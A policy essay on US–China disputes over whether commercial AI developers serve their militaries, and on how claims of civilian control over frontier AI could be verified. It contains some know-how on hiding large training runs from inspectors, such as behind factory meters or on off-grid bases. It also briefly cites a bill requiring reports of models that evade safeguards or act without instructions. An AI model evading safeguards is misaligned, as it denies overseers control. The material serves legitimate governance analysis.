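Mazarr published his essay two weeks before Anthropic's deadline, so it can't show whether the dispute changed any minds. The Chinese leadership does take an interest in AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) notes that a 2017 national plan already made AI with "strong generalization capabilities" a research target, and that Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018. In January 2025 the PLA's official newspaper ran an article titled "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI". According to the introduction to an English version, *PLA Daily translation*, the newspaper's editors check its contents against military and party positions. All three came before the Pentagon's first large awards to frontier developers in July 2025, so those awards cannot have started China's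 interest in AGI.

A before-and-after measure of how threatened Chinese officials feel would be much better evidence, but none appears to exist for 2026. A researcher could apply Xiao's method to PLA publications from before and after Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, and count how often they describe American developers as military suppliers. The wars in Venezuela and Iran would complicate the comparison, because they also made American military technology more interesting to PLA writers. The researcher could partly correct for this by checking whether writing about AI companies grew faster than writing about American missiles and aircraft.

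### Talks between the two governments

Beijing's agreement with Washington in May 2026 to hold AI talks is another clue to how it views US developers' ties to the Pentagon. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn about American AI in the same way.

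The talks continued in September alongside trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Lonergan recounts that American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. When Xi visited the White House later that month, the Chinese account of the meeting said the two countries could work together against the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". The American account announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

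As Lonergan describes them, neither account mentions private developers' military work. She calls the new arrangements confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They don't limit what either country builds, and nobody will verify them. Unofficial experts have discussed military use more directly. In September, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese author's views on which national security uses of AI should be acceptable.

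By September, China had not publicly turned Mao Ning's March complaint into a demand. Chinese negotiators may have raised it in private, or may have seen no point in asking the Pentagon to give up suppliers it had just fought to secure. Beijing evidently did not consider the Pentagon's contracts a reason to break off contact, but its willingness to talk doesn't show how threatened it felt, because an alarmed government could want a channel for AI incidents as much as a relaxed one would.

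## Does the United States treat China's commercial AI developers as civilian?

China's leading AI developers are mostly commercial companies too. Alibaba runs online shops and trades on the New York Stock Exchange, Baidu runs a search engine, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Their private ownership has not been enough to reassure Washington. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies, and American officials have accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese armed forces.

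### What the Chinese state can ask of a company

American suspicion starts with military-civil fusion, which grew out of a policy that worked in the opposite direction. From 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, which helped the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defense policy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that Beijing wants to give the PLA access to civilian technology and make inefficient state arms makers compete for contracts. Chinese leaders have used the term less in public lately, but their goals do not seem to have changed.

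Chinese companies often work with the military voluntarily. They bid for contracts because the work can pay better than civilian sales and lead to subsidies and further orders. The Pentagon attracts technology companies in much the same way.

Chinese law gives Washington more reason to worry. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and Reuters' *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* notes that companies operating in China must give the government data when it asks. If the security ministry asked Alibaba what a foreign customer had typed into its Qwen model, Alibaba would have little legal ground to refuse. A 2010 law also lets the state requisition civilian property during a national mobilization. These laws do not order companies to build weapons in peacetime, but officials can also press a reluctant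 company informally.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

A legal power to demand help does not show how often the armed forces get it. To find out who supplies them, McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly, to include drones, virtual reality training and logistics systems.

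The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues studied the websites and business registrations of the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent organizations.

| Type of supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Total value, where stated | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
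| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Companies that reported no state ownership made up 72% of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Most of the research institutions were civilian universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. But the top 15 suppliers were still mostly traditional ones. Eleven were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties, and state-owned companies received about 63% of the money.

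McFaul and colleagues could not see classified contracts, so the real trade is almost certainly larger. They also lacked some notices from early 2023 and did not classify the many suppliers that won only one contract. A company that reports no state ownership may still have hidden or informal ties to the state, so 72% is an upper estimate of the private share. The study also can't show whether military-civil fusion led these companies to bid or whether they would have bid anyway.

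The private suppliers the study profiles are mostly specialists, which is the more important gap for frontier AI. The one with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, works on speech processing and has close ties to iFlytek, which helped build police surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. Others make drones or satellite software. The study does not profile DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. It is therefore good evidence that the PLA buys AI from civilian firms, but it provides little evidence about the firms that build China's most capable models.

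The sums are also small by American standards. The 243 companies won about $100 million between them, while the Pentagon gave each of four frontier developers an award worth up to twice that in 2025. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon may not spend the full amount, prices are lower in China and the largest Chinese contracts may be secret. Still, the public record shows closer financial ties between frontier developers and the military in the United States than in China.

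### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Congress created the list in Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021. To qualify, a company must do commercial business and operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. It must also have a tie to the Chinese state, which can be fairly loose and need not involve selling anything to the armed forces. Ownership by a military, security or industrial agency is enough, and so is "affiliation" with one. A company can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the defense industry, for instance by holding a military production license, having its offices in a military-civil fusion zone, or accepting state help under a program that serves military-industrial goals.

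The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists Alibaba on the grounds that it is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that manages the central government's shares in state companies, and that it is a military-civil fusion contributor because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Baidu's entry is the same except for the name, and the entry for the electric carmaker NIO is nearly identical. The notice does not explain what these affiliations consist of or allege that Alibaba or Baidu sells AI to the PLA.

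The chairman of the House Select Committee on China went much further on the day the list appeared, saying that the listed companies "are working with the Chinese military against our national interests" (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

Alibaba and Baidu both rejected their inclusion on the Pentagon's list of military-related firms. Alibaba told the state newspaper Global Times that it is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). Two weeks later it sued. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports the company's argument that it has an independent board, no military license and no relationship with the shareholding commission. Alibaba also argued that "a regulator is not an affiliate", since every company in China, including American ones,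 has to comply with the industry ministry.

Judging by the published grounds, Alibaba's argument is persuasive, but the ministry is more than an ordinary regulator. It oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA, and it includes the agency that manages China's defense industry, so Congress had a reason to name it in the law. The weakness in the Pentagon's case is that companies deal with the ministry whether they help the armed forces or just need a permit. The Pentagon may have better evidence that it has not published.

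The Pentagon's 1260H list began as little more than a public warning. Congress later attached penalties to it, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies from June 30, 2026, or, starting a year later, buy their products through others. It also may not give contracts to companies whose lobbyists work for a listed firm. Alibaba fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the Pentagon announced the additions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a listed company is more likely to face export restrictions and limits on American investment.

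Several Chinese companies have won favorable rulings in American courts. In August 2026, one court blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. Another told a lower court to reconsider the drone maker DJI's case, finding merit in the company's argument that the unclassified evidence did not show that it contributed to China's defense industry. By October, Alibaba had won the right to hire lobbyists who also represent Pentagon contractors, though it remains on the list while its main case continues (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

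The list is an imperfect measure of what Washington fears. Its 188 entries include makers of solar panels, batteries and cars, so general wariness of Chinese industry may explain Alibaba's listing just as well as fear of its AI. Diplomacy also affects the timing of listings. The Pentagon published a version of the list in February 2026 and withdrew it without explanation. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List of export restrictions in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid angering Beijing.

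### What DeepSeek has to do with the PLA

In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went beyond the PLA's use of models that anyone can download. According to the official, DeepSeek had supplied technology services to military research institutions and shared user information with the surveillance authorities, and its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and the defense industry. Reuters could not verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about privacy and chips.

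The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* offers evidence that outsiders can check. Over six months in 2025, the PLA issued dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Researchers at military institutions proposed using the models for drones, electronic warfare and command systems, and a leading designer of Chinese fighter jets said his team was already using DeepSeek. But experts at an army academy thought one model was too large for small drones, and found that a smaller one sometimes recommended dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

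But the contracts went to other companies, most of them private. One of the biggest winners was 100 Trust, a hardware company eligible to do classified work. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a contractor can download one, adapt it and sell the result to the PLA without DeepSeek's knowledge. A mention of DeepSeek in a military contract is therefore only weak evidence that the company works for the PLA, though it strongly suggests that the PLA wants its technology. The official's claim about direct services would be much more serious if true, but there is no public evidence for it beyond the official's statement.

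Later accusations added little. In December 2025 nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek on its list, but their letter (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025) cited only the official's statements to Reuters and Jamestown's article in support. A month later, a House committee complained that the chipmaker Nvidia's support for DeepSeek had helped produce a model that the PLA used, according to Channels Television's *Nvidia AI Tech ‘Powering China’s Military’* (2026). Nvidia is one of the eight companies that the Pentagon brought onto its classified networks in May 2026.

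The June 2026 list includes Alibaba but not DeepSeek, although the US government has published a stronger case against DeepSeek. The omission may not mean that the Pentagon found the evidence weak, because a company has to operate in the United States to be listed.

### How far does Beijing direct its developers?

Some research describes the Chinese state as an investor, regulator and customer more often than a commander. The golden shares it holds in some technology companies are often only about 1% of the stock, although they can come with a board seat. The indirect methods that the Cairo Review describes are consistent with this. The procurement notices are too, because an army that could order companies to deliver AI would have less need to hold thousands of small competitions.

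A state can get weapons from a private company by investing in it and buying its products, without seizing it. Sichuan Tengden, a drone company whose founder had designed fighter jets for a state arms maker, received large investments from two regional governments. It then sold the PLA a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases in which a company not owned by the state supplied the PLA with a complete weapon system.

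Beijing's main interest in AI may also be economic. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI rather than for building the most powerful model. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Chinese experts whose views Mazarr summarizes have similar priorities. If so, a Chinese developer serves the state mainly by making factories and hospitals more productive, and Washington has less to fear from a sudden Chinese lead.

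By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's earlier analysis of China's AGI policy argues that AGI has been a state goal since 2017, so Washington would be wrong to assume that Beijing cares only about applications. Both accounts could be true, since a government can want AGI eventually and regard the spread of today's AI as the best way to fund it. Companies would do most of the work in either case, so Washington can't infer from their private ownership which goal matters more to Beijing.

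The United States might learn more from how China distributes its computing power. If Beijing took scarce advanced chips away from online shopping and search and gave them all to one laboratory, this would suggest that it was racing for AGI. The free release of model weights suggests the opposite, since a government hoping for a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its best developers release models the Pentagon could use. But Beijing could stop the releases at any time, and they also help the PLA.

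### The same questions for both countries

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the leading developers? | Private investors and public shareholders | Mostly the same, with small state holdings in some technology companies |
| What can the state compel? | Priority for defense orders and limits on who may use a model, but companies can challenge it in court | Data and help with intelligence work, with no independent court to protect a company that objects |
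| Do they sell to the military? | Yes, under contracts that the Pentagon announces and partly conceals | The PLA uses their models, but direct sales by the leading developers are mostly allegations |
| Can they refuse? | Yes, at a high price | No leading developer is known to have refused in public |

The two systems differ most in what happens to a company that objects. In October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks, they stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and the following April the state fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Ma did not take the regulators to court and largely disappeared from public life. When the American government punished Anthropic after its refusal, the company sued, continued to criticize the government and won one of its two cases.

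This difference matters a great deal to the companies, but less to a rival assessing military capabilities. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other suppliers, and the PLA can download DeepSeek's models for free. Neither military needs the consent of any particular developer. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found that China's work on automatic target recognition and battlefield decisions is similar to American efforts, though it could not confirm that all the products exist.

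Each government asks the other for more separation between companies and the military than it accepts at home. If Beijing copied the Pentagon's test, it could list OpenAI, Google and xAI, because all three have contracts with the Defense Department. Those contracts are a much closer tie than Alibaba's alleged affiliation with an industry ministry. Washington treats China's power to compel its companies as a reason for distrust, yet in February 2026 it threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits.

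Beijing is no more consistent. Its Foreign Ministry accuses Washington of "overstretching" national security to hold back Chinese companies, and in March 2026 it condemned the United States for making technology companies serve military targets. China asks the same of its own companies under military-civil fusion. In June, two weeks after the Pentagon published its list, China imposed sanctions on ten American companies with military ties. China wants foreigners to treat Alibaba and DeepSeek as ordinary businesses, but it has neither given them a legal right to refuse the state nor let outsiders check what they supply to the PLA.

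## What would make a claim of civilian control believable?

If Washington told Beijing that it leaves frontier AI to private companies and has no plan to dominate anyone with it, Chinese officials would have to check two claims. The first is that nobody is using the American models they know about to threaten China, and the second is that no secret program is building others. Patell and Guest make a similar division, which they take from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

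The second claim is harder to check because it is a negative one. A country can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), but it will struggle to prove that it lacks one. Inspectors who find nothing suspicious at fifty data centers still don't know whether the capability exists somewhere else.

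A secret program could also run at a declared site. A company could say that all 100,000 chips there train a chatbot while lending 20,000 of them to the Air Force. Baker and colleagues therefore want to check for undeclared work at known sites as well as for hidden sites.

The first claim isn't easy to check yet. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that five years of serious work would probably make it possible. For AI-enabled weapons they expect only limited progress in that time. Their main proposal for data centers would work roughly as follows:

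1. Trusted hardware in the developer's data center produces a short digital fingerprint of the code, data and model. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The developer later takes the same material to a neutral data center that both countries helped to build and guard. The fingerprint proves that nobody has swapped it.
3. The rival runs secret tests there, for instance to find out whether the training data included pictures of Chinese missile launchers.
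4. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could help with the first step. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make much more progress. Their methods also cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months. A military unit using a finished model to plan a cyberattack might need far fewer chips.

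### What sites, power use and staff can reveal

Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, the coolers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-meter container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. These limits assume that nobody is hiding the site, and a determined government might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

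Counting chips helps to limit how large a hidden program could be. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest. That would leave about a million unexplained, still enough for a very large secret program. New chips would be easier to follow because few companies can make them. If governments tracked each one from the factory, they would only have to find the older ones.

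Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites, at least to the country's own government. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers an American training run that someone has secretly split among many places. A site with 16 H100 chips uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes. Its owner could hide it behind the electricity meter of a factory that uses at least five times as much, and Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 suitable hosts. A run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of a recent frontier model, would need about 131 of these sites for two years. If inspectors visited a random fraction *f* of the possible hosts, their chance of missing all 131 would be

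(1 − *f*)¹³¹

This falls to 5% when *f* is about 2.3%, or 5,300 visits over the two years. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits every year, so a government could manage that many in its own country.

China would be in a much worse position. Parshall assumes that the meter readings are honest, leaves out power that never enters the public grid, and assumes in this estimate that every visit to a guilty site succeeds. A government with a secret program could falsify the readings or put the chips on a military base with its own generators. It is also hard to imagine Washington admitting Chinese inspectors 2,650 times a year, nearly four times the number of visits chemical weapons inspectors had made to China by the end of 2024.

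Large AI projects also need many people, any of whom might reveal secret work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, neither of which requires new technology. If hundreds of well-known researchers left their companies at once and stopped discussing their work, Beijing would have reason to worry. But a government could pick a small team and watch it closely, and the team it needs will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

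This tracking is much better at detecting secret training of a model than secret use of one. An outsider would see nothing unusual at an air base running a copied model on a hundred chips.

### Five measures

A government can also try to make its promises harder to break. Patell and Guest suggest the last three measures below. They also propose new laws on the use of force, not on AI models.

| Measure | What the rival sees | What breaking the promise costs | Who must agree |
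|---|---|---|---|
| Published defense contracts and use limits | The permitted uses, on paper | A scandal and perhaps a lawsuit | The Pentagon and each supplier |
| Limits in statute | The law and any attempt to repeal it | Court cases and a fight with Congress | Congress and usually the president |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | The document and the behavior of public models | Embarrassment, mostly for the developer | Each developer, and the Pentagon for military versions |
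| Tighter oversight of special access programs | The new rules, but not the programs | Trouble with the lawmakers who know | The Pentagon, or Congress for a binding rule |
| Computing power held abroad | The chips, if the host admits visitors | The chips | Washington, the chips' owners and the host country |

Publishing contracts would be the quickest measure. Unredacted contracts would show which uses, if any, the Pentagon had ruled out. But a clause that allows "any lawful use" would only confirm China's suspicions. The Pentagon could also fake a limit by signing a classified amendment or giving the forbidden work to another supplier. Publication would reassure more if the same limits applied to every supplier and the law forbade secret exceptions.

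A statute is harder to reverse than a company's policy. OpenAI and Google dropped their bans on military work without asking anyone, whereas Congress has to vote in public to repeal a law. In 1993, Congress banned work that could lead to new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons, and it repealed the ban ten years later after an open debate that Russia and China could follow.

Governments can also leave a law in place but interpret it narrowly. Patell and Guest give the example of American air strikes on Libya in 2011, which the Obama administration said were not "hostilities" under the law that limits the president's power to wage war. A 2014 bill to replace that law covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. A statute on AI would also have to limit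 what the armed forces do with any model, because a law that covered only commercial suppliers would leave the military free to build its own.

A model specification is the document in which a developer describes how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding to it a principle of respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter. Developers would then train their models to refuse requests such as planning how to cripple another country's government. China could read the document and test the public models, but not the military versions, which worry it more. Anyone who has a model's weights can also undo this training cheaply. Patell and Guest therefore also want government rules that would require officials to record any removal of the principle and allow only a few people to use the altered model. The Pentagon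 would probably object, having just fought Anthropic over two much narrower limits.

Special access programs protect the Defense Department's most sensitive weapons and technologies. The secretary can waive normal reporting for some of them, so only two lawmakers and two staff members on each defense and intelligence committee learn the details. Patell and Guest propose ending these waivers for weapons derived from AI, and promising to use such weapons only in response to aggression. To be reassured, Beijing would have to trust better-informed lawmakers to prevent abuse. That is doubtful, since Congress includes many of the strongest supporters of confronting China. The government could also evade the new rule by running a project as a covert action. The president normally reports covert actions to the intelligence committees before they begin, but in "extraordinary circumstances" can tell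 only eight congressional leaders.

Holding computing power abroad is the only one of the five measures with an automatic material penalty. The United States would put a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it launched an attack that threatened a rival's survival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest prefer chips to money because the United States could leave chips there indefinitely and still benefit from them.

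As with Bostrom's foreign data centers, the penalty is probably too small. In the earlier worked example, the aggressive state valued domination at 50 and safe development at 10, so losing the chips would have to set it back by at least 40. Patell and Guest even mention pledging historical artifacts, because AI cannot make those more plentiful. Private companies also own most of the chips, so much of the loss would fall on their shareholders rather than on the officials who broke the promise. Choosing a host is also difficult, because an American ally might not dare to seize the chips, and Washington would not send its best hardware to a country that China trusted. An aggressive United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

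### The October 2026 Senate bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill for closer oversight of the companies that sell frontier AI to the Pentagon. The bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, how they protect their models, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

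A rival would learn almost nothing from the bill, because the reports go to the Pentagon. They also describe how the companies behave, whereas China wants to know what the Pentagon does with the models. Banks presents the bill as a way to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. If anything, a Chinese analyst might take it as a sign that the Pentagon was supervising its suppliers more closely.

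The bill could still help later. Before declaring its frontier AI to foreign inspectors, a government would need accurate records of who holds the weights and where, and American officials would have some of them. Congress could also require a public summary of the companies covered and the number of their models on classified networks, which would give Beijing a figure to compare with its own intelligence.

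### Military use with inspected training

Patell and Guest expect that any single measure would be too weak, but that several together might be enough. One combination would let the armed forces keep using commercial models but confine the training of new frontier models to civilian sites that foreign inspectors could visit.

Congress would first ban frontier training anywhere else, including on classified networks. Companies would then declare every site with more than, say, 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. Inspectors would count the chips, interview staff and compare each site's power use with the work the company reported. Intelligence agencies would use satellites and chip sales records to search for undeclared sites. The Pentagon could still buy a finished model, adapt it and use it in secret. These inspections would resemble nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors also start from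 a declaration. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the nuclear inspectors' methods could offer AI.

China would learn that the Pentagon probably had no model far more capable than those produced at the declared sites, but not how the Pentagon was using the models it had. A ban on defense work would be a much broader commitment, but China could hardly check whether it was being followed.

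A rough calculation shows why this matters. In the earlier example, an aggressive state gave up pretending only if civilian control removed more than 60% of its chance of domination. It can also agree to a rule and break it secretly. Suppose that if the rival catches a breach in time, the state ends up no better off than if it had complied. The share of its chance that the rule really removes is then

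(share removed if the state complies) × (probability that the rival catches a breach in time)

| Rule | Share removed if the state complies | Probability of catching a breach | Share really removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on defense work | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Inspected training at large sites | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Inspected training at large and medium sites | 70% | 60% | 42% |

With these invented numbers, inspected training removes more than twice as much as the ban. It still falls short of 60%, so an aggressive state would keep pretending, though with less chance of success. Extending the inspections to smaller sites doesn't help here, because smaller sites are easier to hide.

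Inspected training is better at reassuring a rival that fears a secret leap in ability. But if existing models could win a decisive advantage, where they were trained would hardly matter, and only limits on their use would help. The combination also wouldn't limit the bombing campaigns and cyber operations that China complained about in 2026. However, Beijing has not asked for a ban on defense work, and Washington is much less likely to accept one.

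Companies could soon declare large sites, and inspectors could count chips and interview staff using existing methods. Confirming what the chips are doing is harder. Parshall cites recent work which found that training can be distinguished from ordinary use by the pattern of a data center's power consumption. This might expose a site that claimed to run customer service but was training a model. The method could become less reliable as developers train models by having them generate huge numbers of practice answers, because this looks more like ordinary use.

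### Objections

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that limits on AI would hurt the United States more than China. They expect American courts to enforce the limits but the Chinese Communist Party to ignore them, and they think the leading country has more to lose by slowing down. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this point about verification. They would prefer to deny China chips and equipment.

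Their point about the legal brief is right for the use of models but much weaker for large training sites, which inspectors can visit. The risk of one-sided compliance is real, and Washington would probably demand the same access to Alibaba's data centers. Patell and Guest answer the broader complaint by arguing that the United States would be acting in its own interest, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead. But a secure American lead might also tempt a rival to attack before it was too late.

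Openness could also expose secrets and help an enemy choose targets. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself, according to Harack and colleagues. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could let states and companies prove they follow rules without revealing their secrets. As for targets, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Satellites can already find the largest data centers, so declaring their locations would reveal little. Inspectors would learn more from the inside, such as which cooling pump to sabotage. Military data centers are more sensitive. Harack and colleagues suggest studying ones built into containers, which sensors could monitor without revealing their location.

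Rivals may also see a new rule as evidence of a new weapon. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened oversight of AI-derived weapons, Beijing might conclude that the United States had just invented one. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk for special access programs and for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They think the benefits probably outweigh it, because such a rule is only weak evidence of a decisive weapon. Congress could weaken that evidence further by acting early and including the rule among the hundreds of other provisions in its annual defense bill.

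The last objection is that a later government could reverse any of these measures. A new president could cancel a contract policy within a day, and Congress could repeal a statute within months. Inspections have an advantage because ending them would itself warn rivals. The warning might be short, however, because a government that expelled the inspectors could take over the declared data centers and start training at once. A rival would have perhaps a few months before the new model was ready, and the warning would help only if the rival was willing to act on it. North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors in December 2002, and no other government stopped it from testing a bomb in October 2006.
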